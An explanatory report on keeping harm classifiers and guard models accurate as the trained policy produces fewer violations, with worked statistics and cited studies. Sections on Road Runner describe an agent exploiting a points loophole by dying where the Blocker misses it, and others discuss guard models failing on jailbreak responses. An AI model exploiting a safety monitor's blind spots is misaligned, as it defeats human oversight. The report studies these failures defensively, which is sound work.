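# Keeping harm classifiers accurate as the policy they police stops producing violations

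## What is a harm classifier, and where do its training examples come from?

A harm classifier is a machine-learning model that scores how likely an input, output or action is to break a set of rules. The rules may forbid a chatbot from giving bomb-making instructions, a user from posting threats, or a self-driving car from leaving its lane at speed. Developers use these classifiers to train AI systems, by penalising whatever scores high, and to screen running systems, by blocking whatever scores high or passing it to a human reviewer.

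Researchers use the word "policy" for the system that a harm classifier judges. The word comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. There, a policy is the system's way of choosing its next action. A game-playing agent is a policy in this sense, and so is a language model, whose actions are the words it writes. Content moderators also call their written rules a "policy", so to avoid confusion this report calls those "rules". An output or action that breaks the rules is a violation.

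Most harm classifiers learn from examples. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the traditional method, in which people gather thousands of safe and unsafe items, label them according to the rules, and train a model to tell the two groups apart. The classifier isn't given the rules, so it infers them from what the unsafe items have in common and how they differ from the safe ones. If the examples leave out some kind of harm, the classifier may not recognize it reliably.

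Instead of training a classifier on labelled examples, developers can now give a reasoning model the written rules and have it work out whether an item breaks them. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, released in October 2025, work this way. OpenAI recommends them where a harm is new or where developers have too few samples to train on. They reduce the need for examples but do not remove it, because OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled samples can still do better. Reasoning is also slow and expensive, so in areas such as biology and self-harm the company runs small, fast classifiers first and sends only the items they flag to a reasoning model. The reasoning model therefore never reviews violations that the small classifiers miss.

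### Counting a classifier's mistakes

A classifier produces a score, and somebody has to decide how high a score counts as a violation. That cut-off is the decision threshold. Suppose a language model writes 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are violations, and the classifier flags everything above its threshold with this result:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 18 | 2 | 20 |
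| Acceptable outputs | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The violation rate is the share of all outputs that are violations, here 2%. Recall is the share of violations that the classifier catches, here 18 out of 20, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are violations, here 18 out of 67, or about 27%. The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable outputs that the classifier flags, here 49 out of 980, or 5%. Error rates of this size are realistic. The smaller of the two prompt classifiers in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) missed 9.5% of harmful prompts and flagged 4.3% of acceptable ones, on average across seven public tests.

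Accuracy, the share of all outputs that the classifier sorts correctly, is a poor measure of performance when violations are rare. The classifier in the table is right 94.9% of the time, but a program that flagged nothing would be right 98% of the time. Google's machine-learning course includes the same warning about a class that makes up 1% of cases, where a useless model scores 99%.

Moving the threshold trades one kind of mistake for the other. With a higher threshold, the same classifier might catch only 14 of the 20 violations but flag just 10 acceptable outputs, so recall would drop to 70% and precision would rise to 58%. The right choice depends on which mistake does more harm. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, wanted to block every catastrophic action, so their method starts with a very low threshold, accepts many false positives, and raises the threshold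 until the agent can learn its task. Developers of a commercial chatbot must also consider paying users, and *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the reverse procedure, which sets a limit on false positives and then picks the thresholds that catch the most attacks within it.

Precision also depends on how common violations are. If the same 20 violations were spread over 10,000 outputs, with recall and the false-positive rate unchanged, the classifier would still catch 18 of them. But it would have far more acceptable outputs to flag by mistake, so it would raise 499 false alarms, and precision would fall from 27% to about 3.5%.

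### Who produces the violations, and who labels them

In reinforcement learning, the agent itself commits the violations. Developers train a harm classifier, called a cost model in this role, on those violations and use its score as a penalty or a limit while the agent keeps learning. A person or an automatic monitor watches the agent and provides the labels. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) explains why a learned model is useful here. A car may have to leave its lane to avoid a pothole, which is fine at low speed but dangerous at high speed, so a fixed formula such as "time spent off the lane" gives wrong answers. A person watching the whole drive can still say whether it was acceptable.

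A single verdict on a whole drive does not show which moment was the bad one. The cost model in *TraCeS* works this out by giving each step *t* a factor *p<sub>t</sub>* between 0 and 1 and multiplying the factors together:

P(no violation so far) = *p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p<sub>t</sub>*

Training adjusts the factors until the products match the verdicts. A step with a factor near 1 adds no evidence of a violation, while a factor far below 1 means the model associates that step with rejected runs. The agent then learns to earn reward while keeping the average predicted probability of an acceptable run at or above a target, which Low and colleagues set at 0.9. The retrained agent produces new runs, a selection of them is labelled, and the cycle repeats. The main experiments used 12 simulated control tasks, with a hidden cost function in the simulator in place of the human judge.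 The mathematical argument for the method assumes that the cost model is accurate on runs the current policy produces, and it gives no assurance about kinds of runs the policy has stopped producing.

Language-model training can follow the same pattern, with text in place of movements. In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), the model in training writes the responses and crowdworkers label them safe or unsafe. But a model that has already had safety training is a poor source of violations. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of harm classifiers from the team behind the Qwen language models, observes that safety-trained models "rarely generate unsafe output". The team therefore used base models, which have not had safety training, to write the unsafe responses. Several Qwen models then voted on the labels, with a small set of human-labelled examples as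 a reference.

A harm classifier screens traffic on a live service. One that checks the inputs or outputs of a deployed AI system is called a guard model, and social networks use similar classifiers on what people post. On these services, users supply many of the violations, sometimes with the help of a language model, and paid annotators or reviewers supply the labels. Violations are scarce from the start. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found self-harm content in only 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled at OpenAI.

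Social networks publish figures of a similar size, though these measure something slightly different. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put violent and graphic content on Facebook at 0.15% to 0.16% in the last quarter of 2025. This is a share of views, not posts; Meta's *Q3 One Pager* (2022) explains a rate of 0.08% as 8 views in every 10,000. By Facebook's (2021) definition, the figure covers only violating content that people saw because the company had missed it, so the rate among everything people tried to post could be much higher. The figure also depends on the people who label the content. Adult nudity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in the last quarter of 2025, and Meta attributed the rise to changes in how it trains reviewers and organises their work.

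One classifier can serve in more than one of these roles. The Qwen team used Qwen3Guard both to screen a model's output as it is generated and to score responses during reinforcement learning.

### The feedback loop

In every one of these settings the classifier's success reduces its own supply of examples. The loop runs like this:

1. People, or models standing in for them, label a batch of outputs, and the batch contains some violations.
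2. The classifier learns from the labels what a violation looks like.
3. Developers train the policy against the classifier's score, or place the classifier in front of the policy as a filter.
4. The policy produces fewer violations, or fewer of them get past the filter.
5. The next batch for labelling holds fewer violations, and the next version of the classifier has less to learn from.

The fall at step 4 can be steep. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes an experiment that trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, by rewarding it only when Qwen3Guard judged its response safe. A separate, much larger model then judged its responses to a test set of mostly harmful prompts. When the small model answered without first writing out its reasoning, the share of safe responses rose from 47.5% to 99.7%. In 1,000 responses, a labeller would have found about 525 unsafe ones before the training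 and about 3 after it.

Much of that gain came from refusals, as the refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. A second version of the reward, which also favoured helpfulness and penalised refusals, lowered the refusal rate to 5.3% while still reaching 86.5% safe responses. Even with this version, unsafe responses fell from about 525 to 135 per 1,000. The experiment covers one pass of training, so it shows the drop in violations but not how that drop would affect the next classifier.

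Some of the reinforcement learning agents in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) could get a label for a dangerous situation only by entering it. These agents tended to stay out of danger during training, so the model of good and bad behaviour that they were building learned nothing about danger, and they frequently crashed once deployed. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) addresses the extreme case of this problem, a training set with no unsafe examples, and tries to make up for their absence with a written description of the safety rule.

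Unlike training, filtering leaves the policy unchanged, and the service can keep whatever the filter blocks, so examples of familiar violations continue to arrive. Violations the filter misses go unlabeled unless a user reports them or a reviewer happens to sample them. In 2021, Facebook's systems were finding over 97% of the hate speech it removed before any user reported it, but the company warned that this figure didn't measure what they missed.

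### Where new violations come from

During training, it is mainly the policy that changes. Developers make those changes themselves, so they know when the policy has changed and can sample its new outputs as often as their resources allow. On a live service, the users change too. Some are attackers looking for whatever the classifier does not recognise, and a violation that had almost disappeared can return in new wording even though the model has not changed.

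Researchers who study online abuse consider it normal for classifiers to become less accurate over time. The survey *Before the Outrage* (2025) lists new slang, evasion tactics and shifting platform norms as causes of this decline in classifiers trained on a fixed dataset, and cites evidence that accuracy drops sharply when the training and test data come from different periods. Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, add that the change can be hard to notice, because the overall mix of language may barely change while content that the classifier misses builds up in one small area, such as abuse aimed at a particular group. Sometimes the harm itself is new. Between November 2025 and January 2026, Meta removed more than 344,000 advertisements for "nudify" apps, which use AI to make fake nude images of real people. A classifier trained only on older advertisements would have had few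 examples of these, however well it had performed until then.

### Two meanings of "synthetic negatives"

Developers who run short of real examples often invent some. The usual name for these invented examples is confusing because researchers disagree about which class is negative. Google's course follows the standard convention for detectors, in which the thing to detect is the positive class, so violations are positive and acceptable items are negative. Others use "negative" to mean bad, as the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* does when it calls safe prompts positive and unsafe prompts negative.

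As a result, "synthetic negatives" can refer to invented violations or to invented acceptable examples. *SyNeT* (2026), a paper on teaching robots which ground they can cross, uses the phrase for invented hazards. An image generator inserts obstacles into real scenes, and the labels mark them as places the robot must not go. The "hard negatives" in *HaloGuard 1.0* are instead harmless prompts. The developers generated them for every harmful subcategory in its rules, keeping the topic and the alarming vocabulary but changing the intent, for example to a journalistic or defensive purpose. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), on guard models for AI agents, pairs each risky example with a harmless one in the same way. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026) uses "hard negative" for both kinds, covering 3,000 dangerous documents that look safe and 2,500 safe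 documents that look dangerous, as well as 900 borderline cases.

Plainer names avoid the problem. A synthetic violation is an invented example of what the classifier must catch. A safe look-alike is an acceptable example that resembles a violation and teaches the classifier where the boundary lies. The two push a classifier in opposite directions. When the Qwen team doubled the proportion of safe examples in a balanced training set, the classifier began to pass some borderline items that it had previously flagged. A developer who reads that "synthetic negatives" raise recall, and adds safe look-alikes instead of synthetic violations, may well end up catching fewer violations than before.

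## Why does a safer policy leave its classifier short of examples, and why does that matter?

In 2017 Saunders and colleagues calculated how much human time it takes to collect violations from an agent that is learning to avoid them. Their agents played Atari games and were tiny by today's standards, but the calculation applies to any policy. The same experiments also show how violations can come back after almost disappearing.

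The researchers defined one outcome in each of three games as a catastrophe. The agent must not move its paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shoot its own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, or lose a life on the first level of Road Runner. A player can avoid each catastrophe at the last moment, so the person overseeing the agent only has to see the danger coming and does not need to be good at the game.

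A new agent then started to play, slowly enough for a person to follow. For about four and a half hours, one of the researchers watched every frame as overseer. Whenever the agent chose a catastrophic action, the overseer substituted a safe one and the agent received a penalty. The software stored each situation and action with the overseer's decision, and the researchers used these records to train a harm classifier, the Blocker, to make the same decisions. The Blocker then took over for 12 to 24 hours of play at full speed.

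Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the Blocker in place, the agents in Pong and Space Invaders caused none and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the best version of the Blocker cut deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame but did not eliminate them.

### The cost of 120 examples

The overseer's total time is the time per label multiplied by the number of observations to label. Most observations are safe, so the number to label depends on how many the agent produces for each catastrophe. Saunders and colleagues put this into a formula:

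*C* = *t*<sub>human</sub> × *ρ* × *N*<sub>cat</sub>

Here *C* is the total time, *t*<sub>human</sub> is the time per label, *ρ* is the number of observations per catastrophe, and *N*<sub>cat</sub> is the number of catastrophes the classifier needs to learn from. Because *ρ* is the inverse of the violation rate, collecting the same number of examples takes ten times as long when violations become ten times rarer.

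In Pong, the overseer took 0.8 seconds per observation, the agent attempted one catastrophe in every 166 observations, and the Blocker learned from 120 catastrophes. Collecting those examples therefore took 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or a little over four hours. But after about 200,000 frames the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, and *ρ*, the number of observations per catastrophe, rose to around 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples would then take 9.6 million seconds, which is about 110 days without a break, or 67 forty-hour weeks. The whole increase came from the fall in the violation rate, since the forbidden zone was no harder to recognise.

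The software recorded every blocked attempt as an example, so blocking does not have to use up the supply. The supply ran down because the agent learned from its penalties and made fewer attempts. Saunders and colleagues point out that a faster-learning agent can take up more of the overseer's time, because it stops making the mistakes sooner.

The examples can also lack variety. In Space Invaders the agent starts at the left of the screen, near the first of three barriers. After the overseer blocked it from shooting that barrier, the agent stayed to the barrier's left, where it had learned to expect no penalty. For many episodes it never went under the other two barriers, so it never tried to shoot them. Saunders and colleagues estimated that the overseer would have needed 70 hours to collect examples from all three. They solved the problem by starting some episodes in the centre or on the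 right. A single average for *ρ* would not have shown the problem, because the agent could produce many examples of one violation and none of another.

The formula assumes that a person looks at every observation. A labeller who can tell in advance where violations are likely to be will need to look at fewer, and much of the later research on the shortage tries to make that possible.

### The same decline in a language model

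*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) includes a log of unsafe responses during the training of Alpaca-7B, a small language model. A learned model scored helpfulness, and a cost model scored harm. At each step, Alpaca-7B answered a batch of 128 prompts, and the researchers counted the responses that the cost model judged unsafe.

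Peng and colleagues compared two ways of using the cost model: Safe RLHF, the method of Dai, Pan and colleagues, and a stricter method. Safe RLHF limits the average cost. Two responses with costs of −10 and +5 average −2.5, which satisfies a limit of zero even though the second response is unsafe. The stricter method penalises every response with a cost above zero, so a very safe response cannot make up for an unsafe one. In the last steps of training, about a third of each batch was still unsafe under Safe RLHF, but only a few responses per batch were unsafe under the stricter method. The stricter method therefore left far fewer violations for training the next cost model.

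On a separate set of test prompts, the share of responses that the cost model classified as unsafe fell from 56% to 4% under the stricter method. In the Pong formula, this means *ρ* rose from about 1.8 to about 26. A labeller looking for 120 unsafe responses would have had to read about 210 responses before the training and about 3,060 after it. The increase was much smaller than in Pong, partly because the original model gave so many unsafe responses to the test prompts.

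The cost model produced these counts, so any violation it missed was counted as safe. When Peng and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge responses, mostly to different prompts, it rated 28% of them unsafe after the training, down from 76% before. GPT-4o and the cost model had already differed by 20 percentage points before the training, so their disagreement afterwards is not good evidence that the language model had learned to produce violations that the cost model missed. It is still a reason not to rely on a classifier's own flags when estimating how many violations are left. Peng and colleagues also kept the cost model fixed throughout, so their log shows violations becoming rarer but not how that would affect a classifier trained on them.

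### The case that the shortage is harmless

A classifier may not need to be accurate about behaviour that no longer occurs. Users care about how many violations get through, which depends on the violation rate as well as on recall. Suppose a policy produces a million outputs, 2% of them are violations, and the classifier catches 90%. Then 2,000 violations get through. If training lowers the violation rate to 0.01% and recall falls to 50%, only 50 get through. The system is 40 times safer even though the classifier is much worse. On this view, a developer who spends 110 days labelling Pong frames is working on a problem that training has already solved.

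The Pong results also suggest that once a classifier has fully learned what a violation looks like, it can go without new examples as long as the rules and the setting stay the same. The Blocker learned from just 120 catastrophes and needed no more. Saunders and colleagues later applied it to agents with different designs and learning methods, including one they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone, and it blocked every catastrophe these agents attempted.

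This argument is sound for a simple violation and a classifier that nobody retrains. But it assumes that the violation rate stays low however bad the classifier gets, and that any violations that return will resemble the old ones. The other results from the same study cast doubt on both assumptions.

### Catastrophes that came back in Pong

Saunders and colleagues found that the Pong agent never entirely stopped attempting catastrophes, even after it had mastered the game and despite a penalty for each attempt. The agent normally chose its actions partly at random, so it might have been making occasional unlucky choices, or further training might have been erasing what it had learned about the forbidden zone. To separate these explanations, they tested the agent with and without random choices, and with the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) set to either 0.0001 or zero,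 which switched learning off.

| How the agent chose actions | Learning rate | Attempted catastrophes per episode (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Partly at random | 0.0001 | 0.012 (0.004) |
| Always the most probable action | 0.0001 | 0.079 (0.017) |
| Partly at random | 0 | 0.003 (0.001) |
| Always the most probable action | 0 | 0 (0) |

Random choice cannot be the main reason the agent kept attempting catastrophes, because it attempted more without random choice as long as it was still learning. Switching off learning cut the attempts to a quarter with random choice and to none without it. Saunders and colleagues concluded that the agent was forgetting. Once it avoided the forbidden zone, it received no more penalties there, and training on other situations gradually overwrote what it had learned until it tried the zone again. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, the probability it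 gave to a catastrophic action swung between one in a billion and three in ten.

With the Blocker in place, none of these attempts succeeded. The researchers also trained agents that received the penalty but were no longer blocked after the first phase. In all three games, these agents kept causing catastrophes at a low rate that did not seem to be falling to zero. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything an agent could gain from a catastrophe, so the agents had no incentive to cause one.

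In *Look Before You Leap*, a follow-up with simulated robots, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) also saw catastrophes accumulate after an unprotected agent's performance had levelled off. They too suspected forgetting but did not repeat the test with learning switched off.

The rates in the table come from one small agent in one game, so a language model shouldn't be expected to match them, but the comparison between the rows is more useful. A released language model whose weights no longer change is like the agent in the lower two rows, and it may still produce a rare violation if it picks its words partly at random. When its developers resume training to make the next version, the model is like the agent in the upper rows, and a violation that was absent from the last version may return without any attacker's help.

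### The Road Runner agent that got past the Blocker

Road Runner contains a loophole that learning agents are known to find. If the bird dies at exactly the right moment, the player repeats part of the first level and scores more points than an unskilled player could earn on the second. The agent therefore has a reason to die on purpose, which the researchers had classed as a catastrophe.

An early version of the Blocker failed to keep the loophole closed. Deaths were very rare for most of the training, apart from a few brief spikes that did not raise the agent's score, but after 16 million frames the death rate climbed almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. Videos showed the agent running along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the coyote. That part of the screen looks different from the rest, and the Blocker presumably did not classify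 a death there as a catastrophe.

The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames they had used to train the Blocker, then retrained it. The average death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. They did not need to collect new violations, so bad labels must have caused much of the trouble, and a shortage of examples could not have been the only cause. Even at the lower rate, the repaired Blocker would let through about 1,600 deaths over another 16 million frames.

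The episode still shows a flaw in the calculation that made the shortage look harmless, which multiplied a low violation rate by the share of violations missed as if the two were independent. In Road Runner, the agent eventually found a way of dying that the Blocker missed and that also earned extra points, so the Blocker's error drove the violation rate up. A developer who checked the death rate at 10 million frames would have seen little reason to improve the Blocker, but the agent was still trying new things and needed to find only one way of dying that earned points and got past the Blocker.

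A classifier can also meet unfamiliar behaviour when someone applies it to a different policy. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) trained a model to score how safe a robot arm's actions were as it handled an open bag of sweets. The usual training method takes nearly all its examples from a policy that aims only to avoid spills, so the model has little basis for judging the actions it has to screen, which come from a policy trying to pick the bag up. When they trained the model this way, the robot moved erratically and spilled the sweets in 20% of trials. A version that took half its training runs from a task-oriented policy did better. The comparison covered only about ten runs per method, so the 20% figure is a rough estimate.

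The Pong Blocker had no such trouble with new agents. Its forbidden zone was simple, and its examples came from an inexperienced agent that often entered the zone. Nakamura and colleagues faced a harder judgement, and their examples came from a policy that was already careful. Their situation is closer to that of a developer whose language model has had several rounds of safety training.

### Two kinds of forgetting

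In Pong, the agent forgot what it had learned about the forbidden zone and attempted the catastrophe again. A classifier may also lose the ability to recognise violations if developers keep retraining it on recent outputs that contain hardly any. The two problems have a similar cause, but forgetting in a policy is not evidence of forgetting in a classifier. Nobody retrained the Pong Blocker after it took over, so it had no chance to forget. The Road Runner Blocker had not forgotten how to recognise a death in the top corner, because it had never learned to.

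Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) describe classifier forgetting in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*. They trained a model to predict whether a simulated four-legged robot was about to fall, and updated it as the robot learned to walk. They reasoned that as the robot improved, falls would become rare in the new data, and the model would fit the current stage of training and forget earlier ways of falling. To prevent this, they stored unsafe moments separately and drew a fixed share of every training batch from that store. The robot fell less often with their method than with the alternatives they tested, but they changed several things at once, so their main comparisons do not isolate the effect of the store. Their account of forgetting therefore remains a plausible argument.

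Forgetting is most dangerous when it affects both the policy and the classifier. If only the policy forgets, the classifier still catches the resulting violations, which can serve as fresh training examples. A classifier that forgets does no harm as long as the policy commits no violations. But if both forget, the policy repeats an old violation, the classifier misses it, and the policy gets no penalty that would retrain it to avoid that violation. Developers can keep the classifier from forgetting by never retraining it, but then it can't learn about new violations such as the death in the corner.

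### What later researchers tried

Saunders and colleagues ended by suggesting ways to reduce the human labour: building classifiers and agents that learn from less data, having agents seek out catastrophes early, asking people to label only unfamiliar situations, adding explanations to the labels, and having agents predict the consequences of their actions before acting. Researchers have since tried versions of several of these.

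Xu and colleagues deliberately kept violations common. While a person was labelling, they hid the penalty for collisions so that the agent would not quickly learn to avoid them, and they sometimes started the agent next to an obstacle. Labelling took three to five hours per task, at about a tenth of a second per label. The agent also used a learned model of its surroundings to look several steps ahead, and changed course if the classifier predicted a catastrophe. In the simplest tasks, this reduced catastrophes almost to zero. Starting the agent beside danger is easy in a simulator, but doing so with a real vehicle would require someone or something ready to intervene every time.

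When violations are too dangerous to permit, a learned world model can generate simulated ones. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* describes a problem with data recorded while people protect a robot from harm. If someone stops the robot just before a collision, the recording may end in a position that is still safe, though the robot would have crashed a moment later. A policy trained on such recordings learns to treat that position as acceptable. The Pong researchers avoided this problem because they stored each intervention as a label.

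The proposed remedy uses a language model to turn a written safety rule into a cautious cost function. A second model, trained on the recordings, then generates unsafe examples by simulating what would have happened next. The researchers tested this on 17 simulated control tasks after removing the unsafe data. Without the simulated examples, an established method called FISOR stayed within the safety limit on none of the tasks, with an average cost of 10.70 against a limit of 1. With them, it stayed within the limit on 15 tasks, and its average cost fell to 0.60. It also performed the tasks much worse, with its average reward falling from 0.50 to 0.14 on a scale set by the range of rewards in the recordings. Although the remedy was designed to do without real violations, it still benefited from a small number of them. The researchers had kept 100 real unsafe examples per task to check the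 cost function, and safety suffered when they left out the checks against real data.

Other recent methods are designed to get more information from each human judgement. Like *TraCeS*, *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) starts with one verdict per run (1 for unsafe, 0 for safe), but it splits that verdict into per-step costs that sum to it. The dataset must still contain some unsafe runs.

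Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, train the cost model on comparisons collected in advance, and use new labels during policy training only to fine-tune it. They also found that a cost model can underestimate danger even when it ranks every run correctly. One collision often leads to others, so a few runs have extremely high costs, which the standard way of learning from comparisons tends to underestimate. The estimated average cost is then too low, so a dangerous policy can appear to be within its limit. Li and colleagues correct for this by training the cost model to score unsafe runs above a positive margin, instead of only requiring scores above zero. When violations are rare, a few bad runs may account for most of the true average, which leaves little data for checking whether the correction is large enough.

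It is even possible to learn the limits without crossing them. In *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), people give yes-or-no judgements of single runs and say which of two runs is less harmful. In the experiments, the policy stayed within its safety limits throughout training. However, the method may need a very large number of judgements. In the paper's mathematical guarantee, the number grows roughly as 1/*ε*<sup>8</sup> when the permitted error *ε* is small, so halving an already small error multiplies the number by about 256. Practical systems may need far fewer judgements than this worst-case figure, but learning from a policy that never breaks the rules could still require a great many.

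## How does a classifier lose accuracy when violations become rare?

The effect of a shortage of violations on a classifier depends on whether its developers are still training it. Training no longer changes the weights of a frozen classifier, such as the Pong Blocker after it took over from the human overseer. The classifier keeps what it learned, but new violations may be unlike any in its training set.

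A retrained classifier may forget old violations, depending on how its developers retrain it. If they train from scratch on every example they have labelled, the classifier learns the old violations again. Continuing from the current weights with only the latest batch takes less compute, but it leaves the old violations out of the training data.

A classifier can lose accuracy in four ways. Unfamiliar violations and a lower violation rate can affect both frozen and retrained classifiers. Forgetting affects only a classifier that is still training, and a change in the policy's internal representations affects only classifiers that read those representations instead of the text.

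### Violations unlike those in the training set

Training a policy against a classifier mainly removes the violations the classifier recognises, because those are the ones penalised. Suppose a policy produces 900 obvious violations, of which the classifier catches 98%, and 100 subtle ones, of which it catches 40%. Its recall is 92%. Training then eliminates 99% of the obvious violations but only half of the subtle ones, leaving 9 and 50. The classifier catches about 29 of these 59, so its recall has dropped to 49% although its weights haven't changed. This can happen even if the policy never learns to exploit the classifier's errors.

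Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain why more data of the old kind would not help. They studied reward models, which score how good a response is, but developers train cost models in much the same way. The labelled responses all come from the starting policy, but the policy changes as it trains against the reward model. Let *L<sub>i</sub>*(*θ*) be the average error that a reward model with weights *θ* makes on responses from the policy at step *i*. If *θ*° is the best set of weights for the starting policy's responses, and *θ*\* is the best set for the current policy's, then

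*L<sub>i</sub>*(*θ*°) ≥ *L<sub>i</sub>*(*θ*\*)

because *θ*\* is the best set by definition. The two sides are generally equal only at the start of training. Labelling more of the starting policy's responses cannot close the gap, since *θ*° is already what unlimited data would give. The argument assumes that no set of weights reproduces human judgement everywhere, so the best weights for one policy's responses may not be the best for another's. In experiments on summarising and chat, the researchers retrained the reward model on the same labels but gave more weight to responses that the current policy was likely to write. The final policies improved, which supports the explanation, although these experiments measured general quality and not harm.

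A guard model's accuracy also varies with the language model whose responses it judges. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guard models on ten language models' responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round safety training. They measured accuracy by F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100. Llama Guard 3 scored 91 on responses from Starling but 60 on responses from Llama 2, and one version of Aegis Guard scored 89 on Zephyr but 31 on Llama 2. Eight of the nine guard models scored lowest on Llama 2.

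Liu and colleagues suggest that guard models generalise poorly when trained on a single model's responses, and the three guard models with more varied training data did do better. But this can't fully explain the results, because two of the three Llama Guard models did worst on Llama 2 even though all three were trained on responses from internal versions of Llama. F1 also falls when violations are rare, even if recall and the false-positive rate stay the same, so the scores may be low partly because jailbreaks succeeded less often on Llama 2.

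*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a later comparison with human judgement, avoided that problem by using equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. It tested four harm classifiers on responses that four language models gave under five kinds of attack, using about 6,600 human labels. One of its measures was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable item. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. For responses from Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC of the classifier JailJudge ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack. AUC does not depend on the threshold, so moving the threshold could not have fixed the low AUCs.

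This was a hard test, because people labelled only responses that another classifier had already flagged. The harmless responses therefore all resembled violations, and the test left out any violations that the other classifier had missed. The near-chance results do not measure accuracy on ordinary traffic, most of which is easier to judge. They may be closer to a classifier's accuracy after the policy has had several rounds of safety training, when most of the obvious violations have gone.

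Ordinary testing can hide this kind of weakness. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) collected 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets and trained classifiers to separate attacks and harmful requests from harmless prompts. In the usual test, with part of the pool used for training and the rest for testing, a classifier reading the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of 0.996. The AUC fell to 0.912 when Fomin tested on each dataset after training only on the others. Across four language models, the drop ranged from 0.08 to 0.165.

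The usual test was too easy because 11 of the datasets were either entirely malicious or entirely harmless. A classifier could score well by recognising where a prompt came from, for instance from its email formatting. Between 28% and 44% of the most influential features Fomin examined were such shortcuts. A shortcut stops working when the policy or its users adopt a different style, but the score on the old test set does not drop.

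*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reported an even larger gap when it compared guard models on 1,300 published prompts and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy fell from 91.0% to 33.8%, while Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's fell by only 6.5 points. The published prompts were openly harmful, whereas the new ones hid the harm behind a professional-sounding purpose, so some of the drop must come from the new prompts' difficulty rather than their unfamiliarity. Granite's small loss suggests that guard models can avoid such a large drop.

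### A lower violation rate

Precision can collapse even if the remaining violations look exactly like the old ones. Write *π* for the violation rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false-positive rate. The classifier flags a share *rπ* of all outputs correctly and a share *f*(1 − *π*) by mistake. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged output is a violation by dividing the correct flags by all flags:

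precision = *rπ* / (*rπ* + *f*(1 − *π*))

With a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the results for 100,000 outputs are:

| Violation rate | Violations caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47,500 | 500 | 99% |
| 2.5% | 2,375 | 975 | 71% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 999 | 9% |

The classifier is equally good in all three rows. A developer who tested it on a balanced dataset would have measured 99% precision, but at a violation rate of 0.1%, reviewers would find that ten out of eleven flags are false alarms.

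The same formula is simpler in terms of odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not:

precision / (1 − precision) = (*r* / *f*) × *π* / (1 − *π*)

A flag from this classifier multiplies the odds of a violation by 0.95 / 0.01 = 95, whatever the violation rate. When half of outputs are violations, a flag raises the odds from 1:1 to 95:1. When only 0.1% are violations, it raises the odds from 1:999 to about 1:10.

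The same reasoning shows how to correct a classifier's scores when the violation rate changes by a known amount. Suppose the score *p* is an accurate probability for data with the old rate. Bayes' rule splits its odds into two factors: how much more likely this particular text is among violations than among acceptable outputs, and the odds of a violation in general. Only the second factor depends on the violation rate. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and with logit(*p*) standing for ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), the correction is

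logit(*p*<sub>new</sub>) = logit(*p*<sub>old</sub>) + logit(*π*<sub>new</sub>) − logit(*π*<sub>old</sub>)

For example, a frozen classifier trained on a balanced dataset might give an output a 90% chance of being a violation. If the true violation rate is 0.1%, the corrected probability is 0.9%. An output would need an original score of 99.9% to have an even chance of being a violation.

Retraining can cause the opposite error. A classifier retrained on recent outputs learns that violations are rare and lowers its scores, so its recall drops if the threshold stays the same. This becomes dangerous when violations return. If the classifier was trained on data with a violation rate of 0.1% and the rate rises to 2%, an output that scores 10% has a 69% chance of being a violation, but a 50% threshold would let it through.

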